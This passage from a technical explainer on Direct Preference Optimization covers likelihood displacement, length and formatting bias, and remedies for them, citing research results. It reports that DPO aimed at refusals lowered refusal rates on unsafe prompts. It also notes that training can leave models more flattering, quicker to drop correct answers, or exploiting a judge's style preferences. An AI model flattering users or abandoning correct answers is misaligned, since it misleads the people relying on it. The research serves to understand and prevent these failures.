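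Pal and colleagues had earlier proposed that pairs with similar wording cause displacement. In the same test, the number of edits separating two answers did not predict displacement, so similar embeddings seem to matter more than similar wording. A longer rejected answer also raises the score, because nearly all the embeddings point in broadly similar directions. High-scoring pairs often had longer rejected answers.

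### Displacement towards the opposite answer

Displacement is benign if the probability goes to answers as good as the chosen one, but Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse answers. They showed both kinds by training models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The answers were one token long.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
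|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | Variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes, variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never, variants of Sure |

These are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. The "Yes over No" cases are harmless, because the variants differ only in a capital letter or a leading space. In the "No over Never" case, training on two negative answers made the positive one more likely.

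A model scores each token by taking the dot product of the token's vector and the hidden embedding. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the chosen token is "No" and the rejected token is "Never". Because their meanings are related, the subtraction can cancel much of what their vectors share. The remaining direction may match "Yes" better than "No", so the step can make "No" less likely.

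The same thing happened with full-length answers in a safety experiment. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to unsafe prompts, then used DPO to favour refusals. The models already refused often, so in more than 70% of pairs both answers were refusals. After training, Llama's refusal rate on these prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result. These are small models from 2024, and the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

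### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) explains more generally where the probability goes. A language model turns its token scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. A gradient step that makes one token less likely lowers that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability, so the scores of the most likely alternatives rise the most.

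The table shows one such step of size 1 on four tokens, first pushing down the least likely token and then, from the same starting point, the most likely one:

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.0% | 74.3% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down D frees less than one percentage point of probability, but A gains nine because B and C also lose probability. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the model is confident and the rejected token is already unlikely. Pushing down A instead raises the probability of every other token.

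DPO also pushes up the probability of the chosen answer, which counteracts the squeeze while the two answers share the same opening. Once they diverge, the rejected tokens follow text that isn't in the chosen answer, so no upward push offsets the downward push at those positions. Because the model uses the same weights for all text, part of the effect spreads to similar text, including the chosen answer.

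To test this, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the probabilities of the training answers and of others not used in training, such as paraphrases. During DPO, all of these probabilities fell, and they fell faster for paraphrases of rejected answers than for paraphrases of chosen ones.

The probability had moved to the model's most likely tokens. Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen answer, and the sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. For comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens don't necessarily make a good answer, and the researchers suggest that this concentration of probability may explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.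 Training usually takes only one to three passes, so a normal run should show a weaker effect.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same concentration in Pythia-410M and adds that answers that were already unlikely lose disproportionately much.

### Falling probabilities over a training run

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe three stages of the problem. The rejected answer's probability drops sharply, the loss then does little except suppress it further, and the lost probability disperses to answers outside the dataset. Their argument starts from the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities:

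$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi(y_l \mid x)}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi(y_w \mid x)} = -\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}$$

As the rejected answer becomes less likely, this ratio grows without limit. However, the imbalance appears only when the derivatives are taken with respect to raw probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, the two derivatives are always equal in size and opposite in sign, and both shrink as the margin grows. The formula alone therefore does not show that the rejected answer dominates the weight updates.

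Their simulation gives more direct evidence. A small network chose among ten answers to each of four prompts, and two of the ten appeared in no preference pair. The chosen answers became more likely early in training but later declined, while the two unseen answers gained probability. This shift was mild when the chosen and rejected answers both started with a high probability, as on-policy answers would.

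Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and compared its token probabilities with those of the reference model. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-text token's probability fell the most on average. A smaller beta made the fall larger and generally led to longer answers. When the end-of-text token becomes less likely, the answer is more likely to continue, so displacement can directly change its length.

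The same experiments show why developers may still want a small beta. With beta at 0.1, the policy gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one in only 49.5% of held-out pairs, although the implicit reward ranked 71.8% correctly. With beta at 0.01, the policy favoured the chosen answer in 60.5% of pairs, and the model got its best score on AlpacaEval 2. At 0.005, the score was lower than at 0.1. A second model, Tülu 2, stopped producing usable text at 0.005.

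### Why the KL penalty allows displacement

The RLHF objective penalises departures from the reference model across all possible answers, but the DPO loss is computed only on the answers in the dataset. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same loss can also be derived from a weaker objective, which penalises departures only on those in the dataset.

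Let $t$ be the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's. Each answer contributes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, t \log t$ to the KL divergence. The function $t \log t$ is zero at $t = 1$, where the two models agree, but reaches its minimum at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. The total over all answers cannot fall below zero, because the probabilities must add up to one, but the total over just two answers can, so the weaker objective rewards making both of them less likely. Its best policy gives each answer in the dataset at most 37% of its original probability, as long as some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. This condition almost always holds when there are only two answers per prompt.

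This result describes the best policy, not the path that training takes. Still, it suggests fixing the problem by replacing $t \log t$ with a function whose minimum is at $t = 1$. Pipano and colleagues use $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$ and call the resulting method SquaredPO. It works like DPO with a separate beta for each answer, and that beta rises as the answer becomes less likely.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the TL;DR summaries for four passes. Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in every later pass. Under SquaredPO, the figure was 4.21%. After four passes, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the starting model's only 34.7% of the time, against 51.0% for SquaredPO, which is barely an improvement on the starting model. The two methods performed about equally well after one pass, so SquaredPO's advantage in this test was that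 it prevented damage from longer training.

### When a lower likelihood helps

Some researchers regard displacement as an inherent fault of DPO. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that it is unavoidable. Averaged over answers that the reference model would write, the log ratio between the policy and the reference model equals a negative KL divergence:

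$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big) \le 0$$

If the chosen answers resemble typical outputs of the reference model, as they may after it has been fine-tuned on them, their average log-probability must therefore fall. The argument is weaker for on-policy pairs, where the average covers both chosen and rejected answers, so the chosen answers can become more likely if the rejected ones become sufficiently less likely. Razin and colleagues also observed the probabilities of chosen answers rising when they trained on pairs with low CHES scores.

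Whether displacement does harm can depend on how many good answers a question has. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are correct and losing probability on them can be harmful. An open-ended question has many good answers, so the probability can shift from one to another.

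Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether keeping chosen answers likely makes a model better. They trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and a private dataset, using DPO, a hinge loss and IPO (which aims for a fixed margin) with six settings each. They measured quality by using a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

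The best models usually had a mid-range likelihood for chosen answers and a mid-range gap between chosen and rejected ones. With DPO and IPO, very wide gaps were associated with worse answers after about 1,000 training steps. A curve with a peak fitted the relationship between likelihood and quality with about 25% less error than a straight line at both model sizes. The likelihood of chosen answers did not correlate significantly with the length of the models' answers.

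Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit of a somewhat lower likelihood to diversity. Models that gave the chosen answers less probability produced more varied text across prompts, and early in training this went with higher quality. However, these models were less accurate on the factual question sets Natural Questions and TriviaQA. A developer who evaluated them with the reward model alone would miss that loss of accuracy.

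They propose two warning signs that the likelihood has fallen too far:

- **Entropy over the ten most likely tokens starts to fall.** Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability. If one token has 80% and another 20%, the entropy is 0.72 bits. It rises to 1 bit when they are equal and returns to 0.72 when their positions have reversed. In the same way, entropy rises while training weakens the tokens of the chosen answer, then falls once other tokens overtake them. With DPO and IPO, this turning point often coincided with the peak in quality.
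- **The ten most likely tokens lose total probability.** The model then picks unlikely tokens more often, which can make it switch languages mid-answer. This happened with the hinge loss, where entropy kept rising and gave no warning.

Both signs take little compute to monitor during training, and Shi and colleagues suggest using them to decide when to stop. The evidence is correlational, though, and the experiments used one family of models and one reward model as the judge.

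### Keeping the chosen answer likely

The most direct remedy is to penalise any fall in the chosen answer's probability. Pal and colleagues proposed this in 2024 under the name DPO-Positive. It subtracts an extra term from the margin:

$$\beta\lambda \max\!\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)$$

The term is zero when the chosen answer is at least as likely as it was under the reference model, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In the opening example, the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 5. With $\lambda$ at 2, the penalty is 0.1 × 2 × 5 = 1.0, which cancels the whole margin and returns the loss to 0.693. Training can then no longer reduce the loss by making both answers less likely in this way.

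A simpler option is to add the SFT loss on the chosen answer, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, to the DPO loss. Unlike the DPO-Positive penalty, this term keeps pushing up the chosen answer's probability even when it is already higher than before DPO training. Developers have used it to train large models, including Llama 3.1 and Nemotron-4.

*GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without this term on Qwen3-4B, using fresh answers to mathematics problems. Adding the term to plain DPO raised the average over six mathematics tests from 43.5 to 45.7, and every test improved. It also raised the average by 0.7 to 3.2 points for all four tested versions of DPO that contrast whole groups of good and bad answers, although some individual tests got worse. Several runs without the term improved at first and then collapsed. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint,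 so they do not fully reflect those collapses.

Shi and colleagues found less benefit. In their runs, the added term made little difference unless it changed the likelihood of the chosen answers, and then it could push that likelihood past the best level. Leng and colleagues tested mathematics, whereas Shi and colleagues measured a reward model's preference on mostly open-ended prompts. The results fit the idea that a high likelihood matters more when few answers are correct.

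Keeping the chosen answers likely does not protect the model's other outputs. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B using length-normalised DPO with an added SFT term and eight random seeds. Most pairs contrasted a long analysis of a financial filing with a shortened version that left out the figures. The probability of the chosen answers barely changed, and at least 96% of the margin came from making the rejected answers less likely.

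Yuan then tested the model on three related tasks:

| Task | Accuracy before DPO | Accuracy after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting details from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Writing a structured tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Sorting a query into one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% |

The pairs favoured long analyses and did not cover the sorting task, which needed a one-label answer. Some errors were invented labels in the correct style, such as one for a company's total revenues in a given quarter. The correct labels also became less likely, with their probability per token falling on average to about 23% of its former level. The added term protected the answers in the dataset but not correct answers to other prompts. Yuan ran no comparison without the term, so the experiment cannot show whether the term reduced the damage.

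Yuan also cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat standard DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. A new loss alone is therefore unlikely to bring large, general gains, though a variant may still help with a specific problem.

### Choosing better pairs

The squeezing effect is strongest when the rejected answer is already unlikely, which makes on-policy pairs a natural remedy. Yan and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with Baichuan2 models. The off-policy chosen answers were the dataset's solutions, and the off-policy rejected answers came from a weaker model. GPT-4 graded the results, and the table shows how often each model received full marks:

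| Training pairs | 13 billion parameters | 33 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Both answers on-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Only the rejected answer on-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Only the chosen answer on-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Both answers off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

On-policy pairs gave the best results at both model sizes, and their rejected answers lost probability most slowly. They beat fully off-policy pairs by 10 points for the smaller model but only 1 point for the larger one. Pairing a textbook solution with the model's own mistake, a common approach in mathematics, brought almost no gain.

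On-policy pairs are not enough to prevent displacement. The refusal experiment used them, and displacement was still severe because so many pairs contained two similar answers. Razin and colleagues therefore trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which raised refusal rates. Filtering worked when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Adding an SFT term to the loss also kept refusal rates from dropping, but raised them less than filtering did.

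Ren and Sutherland suggest another approach for developers who have to use off-policy data. They fine-tune the model on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO starts to push them down. This made the model slightly worse at first, and ChatGPT, acting as judge, preferred its answers to those of the normally trained model 47% of the time. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred them 69% of the time, and Claude 3 did so 60% of the time. The model overtook the normally trained one because the squeezing effect was weaker.

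## How DPO learns length and formatting

What a model learns from DPO depends on how the chosen and rejected answers differ. In many datasets, the chosen answers are longer and contain more formatting. These differences are much the same across prompts, whereas a correct answer looks different for every question.

### Separating style from content

A feature of an answer is stylistic if a writer could change it without changing any factual claim. The test applies to each answer separately, because the same kind of feature can be style in one answer and content in another.

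Turning a paragraph of cooking instructions into numbered steps changes only the style, because the claims stay the same, but it can still be useful if it makes the recipe easier to follow. Numbering a set of unranked suggestions, however, adds a claim if readers take the numbers for a ranking.

Hedges need the same care. "This drug may lower blood pressure" is a weaker claim than "This drug lowers blood pressure", so "may" is part of the content. Opening either sentence with "It's worth knowing that" changes only the tone.

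Length is harder to classify as style or content, because counting tokens doesn't separate padding from needed detail. Repeating the conclusion makes an answer longer without adding a claim, while a warning about a dangerous drug interaction adds both length and content.

### Why the loss cannot isolate the reason for a choice

A label does not show why an answer won, so training on the earlier pair about the tides makes the heading, the bullet points and the extra fact all more likely. Over thousands of pairs, some of these changes reinforce each other. The token that starts a bullet point is the same in an answer about tides as in one about tax, so a small change to the weights can make it more likely everywhere. The extra fact about the tides helps with few other prompts. This suggests that DPO will learn a regular feature of style sooner than accuracy, even if labellers care about both.

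Collecting more votes does not solve the problem. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) assumes that each annotator adds a personal bonus to the reward of any answer with a certain attribute, such as a list. If every annotator's bonus falls by 0.5 and the true reward for lists rises by 0.5, the predicted votes stay the same. We can therefore use votes to tell whether one annotator likes lists more than another, but not whether a liking that all annotators share is a bias or a response to real quality.

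Ferrara and colleagues also tested DPO on an attribute unrelated to quality. They ended each UltraFeedback answer with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, then simulated 60 annotators who tended to favour certain names. The average bias was close to 1 on the reward scale, enough for an answer with a favoured name to win about 73% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers. DPO raised the probability that the model signed with a favoured name from 50% to 96%.

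### An example with length and accuracy

Suppose that every answer is either long or short, and either accurate or inaccurate. When two answers differ only in length, labellers choose the long one 65% of the time. When they differ only in accuracy, labellers choose the accurate one 55% of the time. Bradley-Terry converts these rates into reward gaps:

$$\log\frac{0.65}{0.35} \approx 0.62, \qquad \log\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20$$

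The best policy multiplies the odds of a feature by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. With beta at 0.1, the odds of a long answer rise by a factor of about 490, and those of an accurate answer by a factor of about 7. Length has three times the reward of accuracy, but 66 times the effect on the odds. If the reference model writes all four kinds of answer equally often, the best policy writes them in these proportions:

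| | Reference model | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Long and accurate | 25% | 88.0% |
| Long and inaccurate | 25% | 11.8% |
| Short and accurate | 25% | 0.2% |
| Short and inaccurate | 25% | 0.02% |

Accuracy improves here, from 50% to 88%, because the model can write answers that are both long and accurate. Accuracy can fall if the model's long answers are less reliable than its short ones. Suppose that the reference model writes short answers 90% of the time, and that 95% of its short answers and 30% of its long answers are accurate. The best policy then writes long answers 96% of the time, and overall accuracy falls from 88.5% to 77%, even though labellers prefer accurate answers.

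The example assumes that the two rewards add up, that labellers' tastes are the same for every prompt, and that the policy can adjust each feature separately. It also assumes that the pairs differ in one feature at a time. If both features vary at random in every pair and the overall rates stay at 65% and 55%, the gaps change only slightly, to 0.63 and 0.22. The largest simplification is assuming that training reaches the best policy. Real runs usually stop short of it and produce smaller shifts.

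### How much longer answers become

Developers noticed the effect on length early. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), which introduced the Tülu 2 models, reports that DPO made the 7-billion-parameter model's answers about 15% longer on average.

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, studied the problem with Pythia 2.8B, using the Helpful and Harmless dialogues and the TL;DR summaries. Chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones in both datasets, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. They trained models with beta at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 and sampled 256 answers from each. The models' answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data, and smaller betas produced longer ones. Labellers had rarely compared answers that long, so their choices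 gave little evidence that anyone wanted them.

The researchers then found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on answers the trained policy had written. A developer who checks only held-out pairs could therefore miss the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats this as a structural weakness of DPO-like methods.

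However, part of the correlation between length and implicit reward comes from how the reward is calculated. The implicit reward is a sum of log ratios over tokens, and these ratios are positive on average for the policy's own answers because their average is a KL divergence. Longer answers therefore tend to have a higher implicit reward even if the policy isn't biased towards length. The doubling in length is better evidence of a bias than the correlation is.

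The size of the effect depends on the pairs. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, compared several methods in four set-ups. Two base models, after supervised fine-tuning, learned from UltraFeedback, whose chosen answers tend to be longer. Two models that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions learned from fresh pairs of their own answers. The table shows how average length on AlpacaEval 2 changed from the starting model:

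| Starting model | Source of the answers | DPO | DPO with a length correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | Other models | +62% | +46% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | Other models | +46% | +41% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | The model itself | +8% | +6% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | The model itself | −2% | −3% |

Meng and colleagues say the chosen and rejected answers in the Mistral instruct set-up are comparable in length. The base models also started out with much shorter answers, so the source of the pairs may not fully explain the difference. Still, the last row shows that DPO does not always make answers longer.

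### Correcting for length in the loss

The length correction in the table comes from Park and colleagues. They subtract $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\alpha$ is the price of each token. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this reward gives

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

The extra term penalises length despite its plus sign because, when the chosen answer is longer, the term accounts for part of the labeller's choice and leaves less for the policy to learn. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer, the pair's weight in the gradient at the start of training falls from 0.5 to 0.38. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62, because that answer won despite being shorter. With beta at 0.1, the best policy gives an answer with 50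 extra tokens odds about 148 times lower than it would without the correction.

In tests by Park and colleagues, the correction kept average lengths close to those of the fine-tuned starting model. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the chosen answers in the dataset. Corrected models with a small beta wrote answers as short as those of standard DPO models with beta at 0.5, but their win rates were close to 20% better on dialogue and 15% better on summaries. Because the answers were similar in length, GPT-4's tendency to favour longer text is unlikely to explain the gain.

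Results with the correction also suggest why DPO peaked early on dialogue, which Rafailov and colleagues had left unexplained. In the first tenth of a pass through the data, standard DPO made answers almost twice as long as the starting model's and reached its best win rate. After that, only length and KL divergence kept rising. The corrected run improved steadily for two passes and ended with a higher win rate, answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that standard DPO quickly exploits length and then fails to learn subtler features of a good answer.

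Meng and colleagues found smaller benefits. They measured quality with AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. The correction raised the win rate by 2.3 points for the Mistral base model, but the other three changes were between −0.6 and +0.8 points.

Park and colleagues set the penalty per token by hand. Ferrara and colleagues instead use the votes to learn a bias term for any attribute that a program can detect. They prove that the votes alone cannot determine the average size of this term, so the result depends on where training starts. They start with the policy equal to the reference model and the bias at zero, and find that the bias term absorbs most of the shared preference. Their method removed 81% to 95% of the shift towards favoured signatures. On MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people judged real answers, it removed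 about half of the length increase caused by DPO, with no loss of judged quality.

### Length normalisation

Another approach changes how the loss combines the log ratios of individual tokens. Standard DPO sums them over an answer. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.02. The sum rises by 6 for a chosen answer of 300 tokens and by 4 for a rejected answer of 200 tokens. With beta at 0.1, the margin grows by 0.2, even though the policy has not learned to favour either answer's wording.

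Length-normalised DPO divides each sum by the number of tokens:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In the example, both averages are 0.02 and the margin is zero. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, uses this form with beta set to 5. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) proposes a related method, sampling the same number of tokens from both answers before adding up their log ratios.

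Length normalisation removes the advantage that comes from counting more tokens, but the labellers' preference for length remains in the data. If labellers usually prefer the longer answer, the policy can still learn to make the tokens in long answers more likely. Dividing by length also gives each answer its own effective beta, which is ten times smaller for an answer of 1,000 tokens than for one of 100, so the loss allows the policy to move further from the reference model on long answers.

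Adding length normalisation to DPO has had mixed results. When Meng and colleagues tried it on the Mistral models, the length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 21.0% for the base model, whose training pairs had a strong length bias. For the instruct model, whose pairs were comparable in length, it fell from 26.8% to 21.7%. *Tulu 3* compared standard DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO, and only length-normalised DPO beat the starting checkpoint overall. But *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), which weights some tokens more than others, reports significantly lower scores on two chat benchmarks after adding normalisation to its loss. It suggests that this may be because the method then maximises the average reward per token at the expense of the answer's total reward.

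Meng and colleagues' SimPO also averages over tokens but drops the reference model. It reduced the correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability from 0.59 under DPO to 0.34. But its answers were longer than DPO's in three of the four set-ups, so removing length from the formula does not guarantee shorter answers.

### Formatting

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, extended this work from length to formatting. They took answers that contained a certain format and removed it, which gave 200 pairs per format that differed in nothing else. This is the test of style applied directly. An unbiased judge would choose the formatted version about half the time. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo chose it, and how often the implicit reward of the DPO-trained Zephyr model ranked it higher, with ties counting as half:

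| Format | GPT-4 Turbo | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% | 37.5% |
| List | 75.8% | 50.0% |
| Emoji | 86.8% | 26.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 80.5% | 72.0% |
| Link | 87.3% | 58.0% |

GPT-4 labelled Zephyr's training pairs, but Zephyr did not inherit most of GPT-4's preferences. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4 rated qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness separately for UltraFeedback, instead of giving a general verdict. Zephyr's preference for links matches the data, in which 3.2% of chosen answers and 2.3% of rejected ones contained a link. But Zephyr also prefers exclamation marks, which were slightly more common in the rejected answers. A dataset's statistics are therefore only a rough guide to what DPO will learn from it.

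A small amount of biased data can greatly increase a reward model's preference for lists and bold text. Zhang and colleagues removed all pairs with bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. Given two versions of an answer, it chose the one with a list 51% of the time. They then added about 500 pairs, 0.7% of the data, in which the only difference was that the chosen answer had a list. This raised the figure to 77.5%. The same share of pairs with bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

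One experiment tested whether a reward model's bias reaches the policy. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts. Four reward models with different biases each picked the best and worst answer to every prompt, and DPO trained one policy on each model's pairs. All four policies used bold text and lists more often than the starting model, which already used both heavily. This was true even of the policy whose reward model was trained on no pairs with either format.

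Online training made the bias stronger. Using a model with lighter formatting, Zhang and colleagues compared one offline DPO run on 60,000 prompts with three successive rounds of 20,000, each on fresh answers. The first round alone produced about as much formatting as the whole offline run, and the later rounds added more. Each set of fresh answers gives the policy another chance to exploit whatever features its judge scores highly.

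Removing every pair with bold text or a list to reduce formatting bias discarded 57% of the data, and the resulting reward model was less accurate on all four parts of RewardBench, a test of reward models. A reward model with separate outputs for quality and formatting chose bold text 50.5% of the time, down from 89%, and lists 53% of the time, down from 92.5%, with little or no loss of accuracy. Developers who label DPO pairs with a reward model could use one of this kind.

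### Pairs that differ in one respect

If DPO learns from every difference between two answers, developers can control what it learns by making the answers alike except in what they want it to learn. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (Zhu, 2026) applies this method to Qwen3-1.7B, using the model to rewrite plain Chinese sentences in the voice of a fictional character. The model writes a plan before writing the new sentence. Zhu wanted DPO to improve the sentence, but ordinary pairs also differ in their plans, so DPO can learn to distinguish the plans instead.

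The remedy, CoT-Shared DPO, copies the chosen answer's plan into the rejected answer. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning before an answer.) Let $c$ be the shared plan and $o_w$ and $o_l$ the two sentences. The log-probability of each answer splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi(c, o_w \mid x) = \log \pi(c \mid x) + \log \pi(o_w \mid x, c)$$

$$\log \pi(c, o_l \mid x) = \log \pi(c \mid x) + \log \pi(o_l \mid x, c)$$

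The margin subtracts one answer's log ratio from the other's, so if both answers begin with the same plan, the plan's terms cancel for both the policy and the reference model. The gradient then has no term that directly raises or lowers the plan's probability, though that probability can still change because the model uses the same weights for all its text. If the log ratios are length-normalised rather than simply summed, the plan's terms are divided by each answer's length and cancel only when the two answers are equally long.

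Zhu compared the two versions of DPO on 150 test sentences:

| | Similarity to the character's style | Similarity to the original meaning | Valid style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.656 | 0.897 | 0.610 |
| DPO with different plans | 0.731 | 0.860 | 0.610 |
| DPO with a shared plan | 0.730 | 0.878 | 0.632 |

The valid style score counts a sentence only if it keeps enough of the original meaning. DPO strengthened the style equally with a shared plan and with different plans, so the shared plan helped by preserving more of the meaning. With different plans, DPO ranked every pair correctly by step 60, and the margin grew from 0.26 to 3.26 by step 220. Zhu interprets this as a sign that the model had found a shortcut.

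The gain is small, and one of the eight characters did better without the shared plan. The implicit reward of the chosen answers also fell during training, so sharing the plan did not prevent likelihood displacement. Zhu had separately discarded pairs whose answers differed too much in length, to keep the model from exploiting length.

The Ling team at Ant Group applied a similar idea to formatting in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025). After ordinary DPO, their models' answers were sometimes unclear or broke formatting instructions. The team built pairs with identical reasoning but different formatting, and masked the loss to cover only the formatting, so that training did not penalise the sound reasoning in the rejected answers. Scores rose on all seven reported benchmarks, including from 57.1% to 63.7% on GaoKao, a set of Chinese university entrance questions, and from 80.2% to 80.6% on the mathematics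 test MATH. The team attributes the gains to fewer formatting errors. If that is right, the extra phase made existing abilities easier to measure, and DPO's sensitivity to style was an advantage.

### When length and formatting are worth keeping

Correcting for length can remove useful content. The Ling team also tried length-regularised DPO, which shortened answers but performed worse than plain DPO, especially on mathematics and code. They suggest that hard problems need long solutions, which the correction penalises along with padding. They give no figures, but Meng and colleagues observed the same pattern on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 68.7% before preference training, 49.8% after DPO and 43.9% after DPO with the length correction. With better labels, it scored 54.5% after DPO and 53.0% after DPO with the correction.

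The developers of Olmo 3 accepted such a loss in their non-reasoning chat model. In a fifth of their unfiltered pairs, the chosen answer was more than about 540 tokens longer than the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues filtered the chat pairs to limit the difference to 100 tokens. The resulting model scored lower on mathematics tests, but the team's informal testers almost always preferred its shorter answers. After reinforcement learning, it overtook the model trained without the filter. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed for each response in that stage.

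Zhang and colleagues found that the answers Chatbot Arena users preferred averaged 192 words and the others 160, and that users also favoured bold text and lists. This gives some support to the defence of DPO that models should write long, formatted answers if people choose them. But the votes do not show how much users value the formatting itself, because longer answers may win by containing more. The test with otherwise identical pairs used models as judges, not people.

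DPO can take a real preference for length or formatting too far. If 65% of readers prefer a long answer, a model that almost always writes long answers disappoints the other 35%. The pairs in Park and colleagues' study also provide no evidence that people prefer answers twice as long as the ones they compared. A reader who wants packing tips as a list may not want a list in a letter of condolence, so applying the same correction to every prompt can overcorrect some answers and undercorrect others.

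Ferrara and colleagues therefore let the developer decide how much of a style is right. Their method keeps the reference model's rate by default but can aim for a different one, such as lists in half of all answers.

*Reward Bias Substitution* mainly argues that setting the rate of one feature can still shift optimisation pressure to another. Zhang and colleagues observed this in a reward model that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases, but not formatting bias. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. In the signature experiment, correcting for gender or race alone removed only part of that attribute from the policy and left the other in place.

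## Tone, agreement and other habits passed on through the pairs

Developers can easily measure length and formatting in the pairs before training, but other habits are harder to find. After DPO, a model may flatter its users more, abandon correct answers more readily or help with requests it used to refuse, although nobody intended to train these habits. They can come from the models that wrote the answers or from the models that judged them.

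### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

SFT on answers weaker than a model's own tends to make the model worse, but DPO can still use them to improve it. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can improve from pairs in which neither answer is better than its own, as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one. They call this gap in quality the "delta".

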